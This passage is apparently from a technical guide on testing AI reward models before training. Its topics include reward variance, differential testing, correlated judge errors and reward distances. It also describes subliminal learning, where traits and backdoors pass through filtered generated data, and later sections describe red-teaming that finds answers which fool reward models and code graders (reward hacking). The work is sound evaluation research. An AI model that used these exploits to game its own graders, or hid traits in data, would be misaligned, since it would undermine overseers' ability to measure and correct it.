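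- It has to compute the variance separately for each prompt and then average. A component that gives every answer about cooking a 5 and every answer about medicine a 2 has a well-spread histogram but no reward variance.
- A pass applies only to the policy that wrote the answers. The team has to repeat the test for a new starting policy, and can repeat it during training.

Suppose the new reward model, with 87% measured accuracy, has an average variance of 0.06, against 0.50 for the baseline. It passes the audit but fails this clause. Its minimum training time under the theorem is about twice the baseline's, and the actual slowdown could be larger. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide each prompt's scores by their spread. This should help when the gaps between scores are small but correct, although it also magnifies noise. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also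 held with GRPO.

If a grader passes a share p of the answers to a prompt, the reward variance on that prompt is p(1 − p). This variance is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. A grader can therefore have an overall pass rate of 50% and still be useless, if it passes every answer to half the prompts and none to the rest.

### Harmless rewording

A reward model should respond to meaning and ignore changes in wording that don't affect it. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether reward models respond to meaning. They took pairs of similar instructions with different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models, and checked whether a reward model scored each instruction's own answer above the other's. A 7-billion-parameter model was right in 53.6%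 of cases, barely better than chance, while three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, reached about 83%. The test needs no new preference labels, and a reversed reward model would fail it. Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if some rewording reverses the model's preference without changing the content or which answer people prefer. To find such rewordings, the researchers identified the five tokens in each answer that most affected the gap between their scores and had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the model's preference reversed.

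On pairs about harmlessness that the models had initially judged correctly, the first attack reversed 41% of preferences for one leading reward model, 38% for another and 53% for a model trained for safety. In a second attack, the researchers appended a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one, which reversed 36%, 33% and 76% respectively.

These rates come from a search for wordings that reverse preferences, so ordinary paraphrases would reverse fewer. They also depend on GPT-4o's judgement of which paraphrases kept the original meaning. The appended sentences are weaker evidence of a fault, because a reader might reasonably think less of an answer that warns it "may be harmful or misleading". The rates are still relevant to training under strong optimisation pressure, because a policy also tries many wordings and learns to repeat those that score well.

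For an acceptance test, the team could paraphrase both answers in each of 1,000 pairs once, count the reversals and compare the rate with the baseline's. The team should choose the paraphrasing model itself and not tell the designer which one it chose. A detector trained in the same study to spot rewordings that reverse preferences was 94.6% accurate on GPT-4o's rewordings but only 72.5% accurate on Claude's, so good results with one paraphraser may not carry over to another. A component that gives every answer the same score would also pass the check, because it never reverses a preference.

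### Traits hidden in training data

Content checks can fail in another way when the component writes training data, because a model can pick up a trait from data that have no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment also passed through number lists in this way.

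Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary prose. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and filters discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or contained a word related to dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences described dolphins as vicious bullies, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and AI judges, not people, checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

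A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data unrelated to that trait. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJδ. The dot product of that step with δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the data are about.

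*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original proof covers only the first training step from a shared starting point. The proof also doesn't quite fit the owl experiment, where the teacher had a different prompt, not different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes that result to the student learning an internal shift that imitates the prompt's effect.

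Researchers have disagreed about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. The trait also faded when the instructions placed before each conversation differed between training and testing. In one comparison, the student named wolves in 50% of answers with matching instructions and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

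The dependence on LoRA turned out to result from settings and the amount of data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

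Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but it can happen without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked mostly with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 points. When the two had different architectures, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Feng and colleagues review cases in which traits passed between model families through ordinary answers. Later work attributed this transfer to faint traces of the trait in the text, which readers and AI judges could often identify.

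A data filter can pass on a trait just by choosing which examples to keep. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues tested, researchers select the pairs from an existing preference dataset where telling a model to love owls most increases its leaning towards the preferred answer. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the preference for owls, even though people could read every pair and find nothing wrong. This is relevant to arrangements like the one in *RSI-Prime*, where GLM-5.3 learned from decisions that GLM-5.3 had approved. Most of these studies test simple preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to learned capabilities and backdoors.

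A team that checks generated data for wrong answers, banned subjects or poor formatting can certify those properties, but not that the data are free of the generator's traits. A two-sample test could sometimes detect those traits. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher used. In one family of small models, these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so comparing number frequencies could have exposed the signal. In another family they preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The comparison also requires data from the same model without the trait, which a team may not have if it doesn't know what trait to look for.

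In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) examine weights instead of content. They fine-tune one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and look for the direction of weight change most consistent across the resulting models. They then amplify that change and see how the model behaves. In their tests, this revealed animal preferences without anyone naming the animals in advance. The method always returns a direction, whether or not a trait exists, so they recommend it as a screen.

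A trial run on a sample of the data can miss the problem too, since a student that doesn't learn a trait from 10,000 examples may learn it from 500,000. Feng and colleagues advise auditors to consider how the data will be used. For an acceptance test, that means specifying the training method and the amount of data in the interface. The team can also require a generator that doesn't share a base model with the policy, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and can test the generator for the traits it most wants to avoid.

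## Comparison with a component people built

The team can also compare the new reward model with the one it already uses. In *differential testing*, people run two programs on the same inputs and examine the cases where the outputs differ. Running both models takes only computing time, so the team can search a large pool of unlabelled pairs for disagreements and have its labellers focus on those.

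### Labelling only the disagreements

When two reward models pick the same answer from a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair does nothing to separate their accuracies. When they pick different answers, exactly one of them is right. Let d be the share of pairs on which they disagree, and p the share of those disagreements in which the new model is right. Then

new accuracy − baseline accuracy = d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (2p − 1)

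Suppose the new model and the baseline disagree on 150 of the team's 1,000 pairs, and the labellers side with the new model on 120 of them. With d = 15% and p = 0.8, the difference is 0.15 × 0.6, or nine points, which is the gap between 87% and 78%. The full results would look like this:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 750 | 120 |
| New model wrong | 30 | 100 |

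The team needs only the counts of 120 and 30 to calculate the difference, so it can label 150 pairs in 75 hours instead of 1,000 pairs in 500 hours. The result is also more precise if the team has measured d on a large unlabelled sample. Its standard error is then about 1 point, compared with 1.7 points for two separate audits of 1,000 pairs each.

The saving applies only to measuring the difference in accuracy. If the baseline's 78% comes from last year's questions, the team knows that the new model is nine points better but not how accurate either one is now. To measure the new model's own accuracy as precisely as the audit did, the team would also have to label about 850 agreed pairs, which would mean labeling the whole audit set.

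When people compare a new grader with an old one, they should count the outputs that only the new grader passes separately from those that only the old one passes. Suppose the new grader passes 300 outputs that the old one fails, and 60 of these are wrong. The old grader passes 200 that the new one fails, and 150 of these are wrong. Switching graders then removes 150 accepted errors and adds 60. If a component can give more than two answers, the old and new components can disagree and both be wrong, so people have to mark both answers in every disagreement.

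### Errors that both components make

The new model in the table is wrong on 130 pairs. The comparison reveals 30 of these errors, because both models choose the same wrong answer on the other 100. The formula would still give nine points if the models shared 500 wrong answers.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a common argument for writing safety-critical software twice. The argument is that people could run both versions on huge numbers of inputs and assume that an output was correct whenever the two agreed. This works only if separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

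Researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

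Every program was right on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. One pair, with a program from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, where about two would be expected. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

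Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper limits its conclusion to the one problem it tested. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

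Knight and Leveson's programs each produced 241 results per input, so two programs that failed on the same input could still have produced different results, which would have revealed the fault. Comparing two reward models that choose between two answers can't reveal an error they share, because if both are wrong they have made the same choice.

### How often language models err together

Language models also share mistakes, even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports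 the same trend.

Recent judges show the same pattern on the kind of task the reward model does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both make exactly the same mistakes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, although the small models were right on just two thirds or so of the pairs.

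Adding judges helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models together carried about as much information as two independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

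The correlation determines how much a differential test can expose. If two components have error rates e₁ and e₂ and error correlation ρ, the share of pairs on which both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

With error rates of 13% and 22%, this is 2.9% + ρ × 13.9%. The 10% in the team's example therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, close to what Hossain and colleagues found among leading judges.

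| Error correlation | Pairs to label out of 1,000 | New model's errors exposed, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 293 | 101 |
| 0.07 | 273 | 92 |
| 0.51 | 150 | 30 |

Comparing the new component with a similar baseline is easy but misses most of the errors. The team would learn more from a baseline of a different kind, such as a set of explicit rules, than from another network trained on the same preference data. Even then, the two will share some errors because certain questions are hard for everyone, as the geometry was for the students.

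Comparing the component with several baselines leaves the same gap. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that committee members disagree because of their individual errors, so their disagreement does not reveal an error they all share. The paper also cites a proof that correlations between models, taken two at a time, do not determine how often all the models are wrong at once. The team can measure that rate only by labelling a random sample of the pairs on which every model agrees.

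### Rewards that look different and teach the same thing

Counting disagreements works when a component makes choices. Many reward functions, especially in robotics, instead score every step, and two of them can give completely different scores while favouring the same behaviour.

A robot earns 10 points for reaching a door. Someone adds a point for each metre the robot moves towards the door and subtracts one for each metre it moves away. Walking back and forth earns nothing extra, and the robot gets the same total bonus on every route from the same starting place to the door. So the best route doesn't change, although nearly every step now has a different score. The bonus makes learning easier because the robot gets feedback before it first reaches the door.

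This is *potential-based shaping*. Let s be the robot's state before a step, s′ its state afterwards, and Φ any function that gives each state a number. Here Φ is minus the distance to the door. The shaped reward adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, the intermediate terms cancel and the total bonus is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first part shrinks to nothing on a long path. The second depends only on where the robot started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

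Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action the robot took, and S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. If someone adds a shaping term to R, the extra terms in this formula cancel exactly, so every shaped version of a reward has the same standard form. The tester then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, and the distance is

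√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change this distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones, so it would reveal the sign error that leaves a histogram of scores unchanged.

The team's reward model gives each finished answer a single score. For such a model, the counterpart of shaping is adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a question. The constant can differ between questions, but it never changes which answer to a question scores highest. The team should therefore subtract each question's average score before correlating the two models' scores.

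### What the distances bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for reward B, its loss under reward A, compared with the best policy for A, is at most

16 × K × (size of A) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the two optimal policies take any given step than it occurs in the test sample. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and a distance of 0.01, it allows a loss of 160 times the size of A, but a policy that earned a reward the size of A at every step would collect only 100 times that amount.

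K matters more than the looseness, because a sample that misses the important steps can make a bad reward look perfect. The researchers built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where its value is higher than at the real goal. An expert never went near that spot, and on the expert's steps Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005, about the same as the true reward's distance from itself. On a mixture of expert and random steps, the distance was 0.397. Training leads policies to such spots, and a policy trained on Mirage ended with a true score of −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

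Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that also take account of how the environment behaves. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 2 points for one and nothing for the other is worth the same on average as paying 1 for each. STARC treats such rewards as equivalent, and EPIC may not. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The loss under A from preferring one policy to another according to B is at most

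U × (best total under A − worst total under A) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. EPIC gives neither bound in this form. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same total.

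In tests on small random environments with 32 states, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In larger environments, people have to estimate the distance from samples, which can distort it badly. In a simulated robot arm, the true distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so a team could use them to rank candidates but not to apply a fixed pass mark. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) makes a similar point about EPIC, which people can compute exactly only in small environments.

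Both distances are most useful when people have the true reward for comparison, but a team usually has only its baseline. If the baseline is 0.2 from the true reward and the new reward is 0.3 from the baseline, the new reward is between 0.1 and 0.5 from the true reward, so it may be better than the baseline or much worse.

### Eureka and the rewards that experts wrote

AI-written rewards can outperform human-written ones even when the two look very different. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a robot simulator, with the reward left out. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs. The system trained a policy on each, scored the policies with the benchmark's measure of success, and showed GPT-4 the best program along with a record of how the value of each reward term changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more. The system ran this process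 five times per task, with five rounds in each run, so it could try up to 400 programs.

The researchers compared the winning rewards with ones written by the experts who had designed the tasks. They report that, across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since it corresponds to 24 tasks, and the detailed results describe Eureka as equal to or better than the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Each side had an advantage, since people had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, and Eureka could query the measure of success hundreds of times during its search.

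Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively yet did much better than them. Shaping may explain part of this, but a rule that rejected any reward far from the human one would probably have discarded some of the best ones.

Eureka could ignore the human rewards because it had a human-made measure of success for selecting among its own. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls reliance on such a measure Eureka's key limitation. Ma and colleagues also showed 20 people videos of two running robots, one trained with the best Eureka reward and the other with a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to written human comments. Most people preferred the second robot, although it was slower.

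Later systems mostly changed how they search for reward programs. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree of earlier programs and combines ideas from different branches, and it reports better results than Eureka on 17 control tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compared six such methods with equal training budgets and found few consistent differences. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, and they tended to be simple.

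That study also checked the human-written measures of success, and some were poor. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the available score, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching an itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were two of the study's authors, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. So a reference that people built can be wrong in ways that neither a comparison nor a quick look at a video reveals.

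### A component meant to surpass its baseline

A team that wants a better reward model should expect disagreements, and someone has to decide which model is right. The formula assumes that the labellers always can. If they err at random on a share e of the disagreements, the measured gain shrinks to

d × (2p − 1) × (1 − 2e)

With e = 20%, the team's nine-point gain is measured as 5.4 points, less than the seven needed to go from 78% to 85%. Errors are more likely here than in the audit as a whole because pairs that two decent models disagree on tend to be hard.

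Errors that the labellers share with the baseline distort the comparison more. If they affect 40 of the 120 pairs on which only the new model is right, the new model wins 80 disagreements and loses 70, so a real gain of nine points looks like a gain of one. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when a language model marked other models' answers against its own. It underrated every model more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

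The team can respond by checking each disagreement closely, because there are few of them. The 500 hours that the original audit took would allow more than three hours for each of the 150 pairs, enough for a specialist to check sources. The specialist should not know which model chose which answer, and should be free to leave a pair undecided. With 100 wins, 30 losses and 20 undecided pairs, the gain is between five and nine points. If the pass mark falls inside that range, the team has not shown that the component meets it. Training a policy on each reward, as Eureka did, avoids judging individual scores but loses the advantage of testing before use.

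Instead of deciding who is right, the team can limit how far the new model departs from the baseline. With both models on the same scale, let b be the baseline's score for an answer and n the new model's. The team trains on

b + (n − b, cut off at −c and +c)

No answer's score then moves by more than c, so the new model can reverse the baseline's choice only if the baseline's two scores are less than 2c apart. With c = 0.5, that is a lead of under one point, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of at most 73% for the baseline's choice. The average score of any policy also changes by at most c, so the best policy for the combined reward scores at most 2c below the best possible on the baseline's scale. Unlike the EPIC bound, this holds for every answer a policy might write, and people can confirm it by reading one line of code. But it protects only what the baseline measures,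 and it preserves the baseline's confident mistakes, which a better component should correct.

A third approach is to fall back to something safe whenever the two components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that did this. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The equivalent in training is to skip any training example on which the components disagree.

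The table applies these rules to the team's 1,000 pairs. For the limited departure, it assumes that the new model can reverse 90 of the 150 disputed choices and is right on 70 of those 90.

| What happens when the models disagree | Pairs used | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline decides | 1,000 | 78% |
| The new model decides within a limit | 1,000 | 83% |
| The new model decides | 1,000 | 87% |
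| The team skips the pair | 850 | 88% |
| People decide, without error | 1,000 | 90% |

Skipping the disputed pairs barely improves accuracy and removes many of the hard examples from which a policy could learn most. Having people decide gives the best result, but at a disagreement rate of 15%, they would have to spend 75,000 hours labelling for a million training pairs. Accuracy would still reach only 90%, because both models choose the same wrong answer on the remaining 100 pairs, so no disagreement flags those pairs for review.

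## Red-teaming reward models

The audit counts errors the new reward model shares with the baseline, but only among answers the starting policy ordinarily writes. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the team also needs to search for the answers the reward model overrates most.

People *red-team* a system when they attack it on purpose to find its faults. To red-team a reward model r, they look for a question x and two answers, a and b, such that

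r(x, a) > r(x, b), although people judge a to be worse than b

Most red-teaming of AI looks for prompts that make a finished model write something harmful. Red-teaming a reward model tests its scores instead, and people can do it before training a policy on them. Neither test can replace the other. A policy may refuse every harmful request even though the reward model scores harmful answers above refusals, and further training with that reward model could then undo the refusals.

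### Five ways to search

| Method | What the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cases | A guess about what the reward model gets wrong | A few minutes of a person's time per case |
| Best of many samples | The score of each finished answer | 1,000 scores for the best of 1,000 |
| Guided search | The score of each unfinished answer | 1,000 scores for a 200-token answer, with five options per token |
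| Trained attacker | The scores of many thousands of answers | A training run, then very little per attack |
| Attack from inside | The reward model's weights, or a grader's source code | Depends on the method |

Hand-written cases reveal only the faults someone thought of. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples requires no theory about what is wrong, but it finds only answers the starting policy already writes occasionally. Guided search builds an answer token by token, keeping the continuation that scores best. A trained attacker is a separate policy that learns from its successes. Both guided search and a trained attacker can reach answers that sampling would almost never produce.

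Access to a reward model's internals also helps people recognise an attack. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a network to identify from the reward model's internal signals which high scores a trained attacker got by exploiting the model.

The team has the delivered program, so it can use all five methods. It should withhold the results from the designer, as it does with the audit pairs.

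### What attackers have found

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack three reward models that were then among the top performers on a public benchmark. For an answer y that scored above average on the target r₁, the attacker earned

r₁(x, y) − λ × r₂(x, y)

where r₂ is a second reward model and λ was between 8 and 12. The attacker therefore learned to write answers that scored well on the target and very badly on the second model, which stood in for human judgement during the search. Four people then judged 50 attacks per method, without knowing which method had produced which answer. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the reward model but not the people.

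| Reward model | Trained attacker | Swapping words for synonyms | Ordinary policy, trained for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers without punctuation, for example, and another to long answers with nonsense in the middle. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a collection of old attacks is a poor test of a new reward model. Like a comparison with a baseline, the method also misses answers that both reward models overrate, because the attacker gets no reward for finding them.

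The researchers repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 of the attacks to its training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retraining it from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Adding many more attacks made the trained policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were so alike. Two rounds of attack and repair, with the policy training that followed, took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the usual process.

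A reward model can also underrate good answers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used guided search to find both overrated bad answers and underrated good ones. To find the overrated answers, they trained a policy on reversed preferences to write bad answers. At each step, they took its five most likely next tokens and favoured those that the reward model scored highly. To find the underrated answers, they used a well-behaved policy and favoured tokens that the reward model scored low. Simpler methods, such as random rewording, found overrated answers about as well but largely failed to find underrated ones.

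Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained two reward models from scratch with about 10% more data, made from these failures. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs each, these drops could be chance. The researchers also disguised answers in four ways not used in the search, such as padding them or misspelling harmful words. The retrained models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Fine-tuning an existing reward model on the failures alone needs less training, but it cut accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

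*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attacked a reward model and a policy together. A language model assembled requests for harmful content from lists of topics, roles, goals and framings, choosing elements more often if they had worked before. It also wrote a harmful and a safe answer to each request. The researchers scored both answers with the reward model, and separately had the policy answer the request. In the worst cases, the policy wrote something harmful and the reward model gave it a high score, so training would reinforce the harm.

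The first search exposed faults at a rate of 63.5%. The researchers repaired the reward model, used it to retrain the policy, and attacked again, and the rate fell to 4.3%. Both figures measure the reward model and the policy together, so they don't show how much the reward model itself improved. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 96% of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones.

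The same attacker produced both rates, so HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, provides better evidence. On HarmBench, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. The same repair process with 10,800 general-purpose safety examples reached 88%. The policy's refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%, and would have reached 19% without training data meant to prevent this.

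### Where to look first

A search goes faster if people have some idea of what the reward model rewards. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to find out. One language model writes rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A second uses a rubric to compare pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics that lead it to the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model trained on the choices of ordinary chat users, the resulting rubrics matched about 76% of its choices on new pairs.

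These rubrics put concrete output, such as code or a list of names, above accuracy. They also favoured a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise, and marked down answers that declined to guess. A second reward model, trained on the choices of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, led to rubrics that stressed directness and penalised invented details. In a third case, a reward model for web pages preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

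A rubric of this kind is only a hypothesis about the reward model. It leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained, and a rare fault would hardly change the rate of agreement. But each criterion suggests a test. If the rubric mentions a confident tone, the team can have specialists prepare 200 pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong. A reward model that is right on 87% of ordinary pairs should choose the wrong answer in about 26 of these. If it does so in 120, the team has confirmed a fault that an audit of ordinary pairs could have missed.

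Much smaller samples can also produce useful suggestions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs, tested them by changing the answers, and identified six likely biases, including one towards needless elaboration. Training on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of such faults.

### How to read an attack rate

An attack rate depends as much on the attacker as on the component. The clearest measurements come from graders for computer code, in the November 2026 version of Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a real bug and a grader runs tests on the fix. Rajan counted a task as exploitable if the attacker's fix passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on the same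 inputs.

| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable, counting only inputs that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The graders were the same in every row. The right-hand column is stricter because a fix that differs from the reference somewhere else may be a valid alternative. Three runs of the stronger attacker each exposed 28 or 29 tasks, but together they exposed 35 different tasks, or 71%. The figure "22% of tasks are exploitable" therefore gives little information about these graders on its own.

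Some apparent exploits were correct solutions. When the stronger attacker had not seen the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that fix, since the right answer is often the shortest way to pass the tests. Without a check for correct solutions, the weaker attacker's exploit rate would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes similar errors in attacks on chatbot filters, where a raw success rate can include filter outages and refusals that a judge misread.

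Attack success rates on reward models need a similar correction. A reward model that is right on 87% of pairs is wrong on 13% without any attack, so an attack success rate of 15% would mean very little. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues also used a stricter rule that counted an attack only if the response's true quality fell roughly in the bottom few per cent of ordinary answers. The team can run the same attack, with the same budget, on its baseline as a useful reference point.

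AI judges can understate or overstate how often attacks succeed. On the Llama-Nemotron reward model, one judge counted 24% of the trained attacker's answers as successes, while people counted 83%, possibly because the attacks fooled the judge as well. On the Skywork model, another judge counted 56% of the synonym attacks as successes, while people counted 20%.

An attack rate also does not predict how often a policy will exploit a component. Rajan examined 873 bug fixes that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding model. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong, and 2.3% of those in a second collection. Unlike an attacker, the models that wrote these fixes were trying to solve the task. Stronger optimisation pressure could raise the share of wrong fixes.

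### When a search finds nothing

If an attacker finds no way to cheat a grader, that shows only that this attacker failed with this budget. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to cheat the graders of 61 scientific tasks, and it never succeeded. In a different test, the reference outputs for 40 tasks were then damaged in known ways and run through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including four that the agent had tried and failed to cheat. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it passed tables whose other results were missing.

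More attempts by the same attacker may not help find a fault. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in one grader that an attacker found twice when it could read the grader's code. No attacker found it in 49 attempts without the code.

Exhaustive searches are uncommon. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring every two-token answer would take the researchers 95 years.

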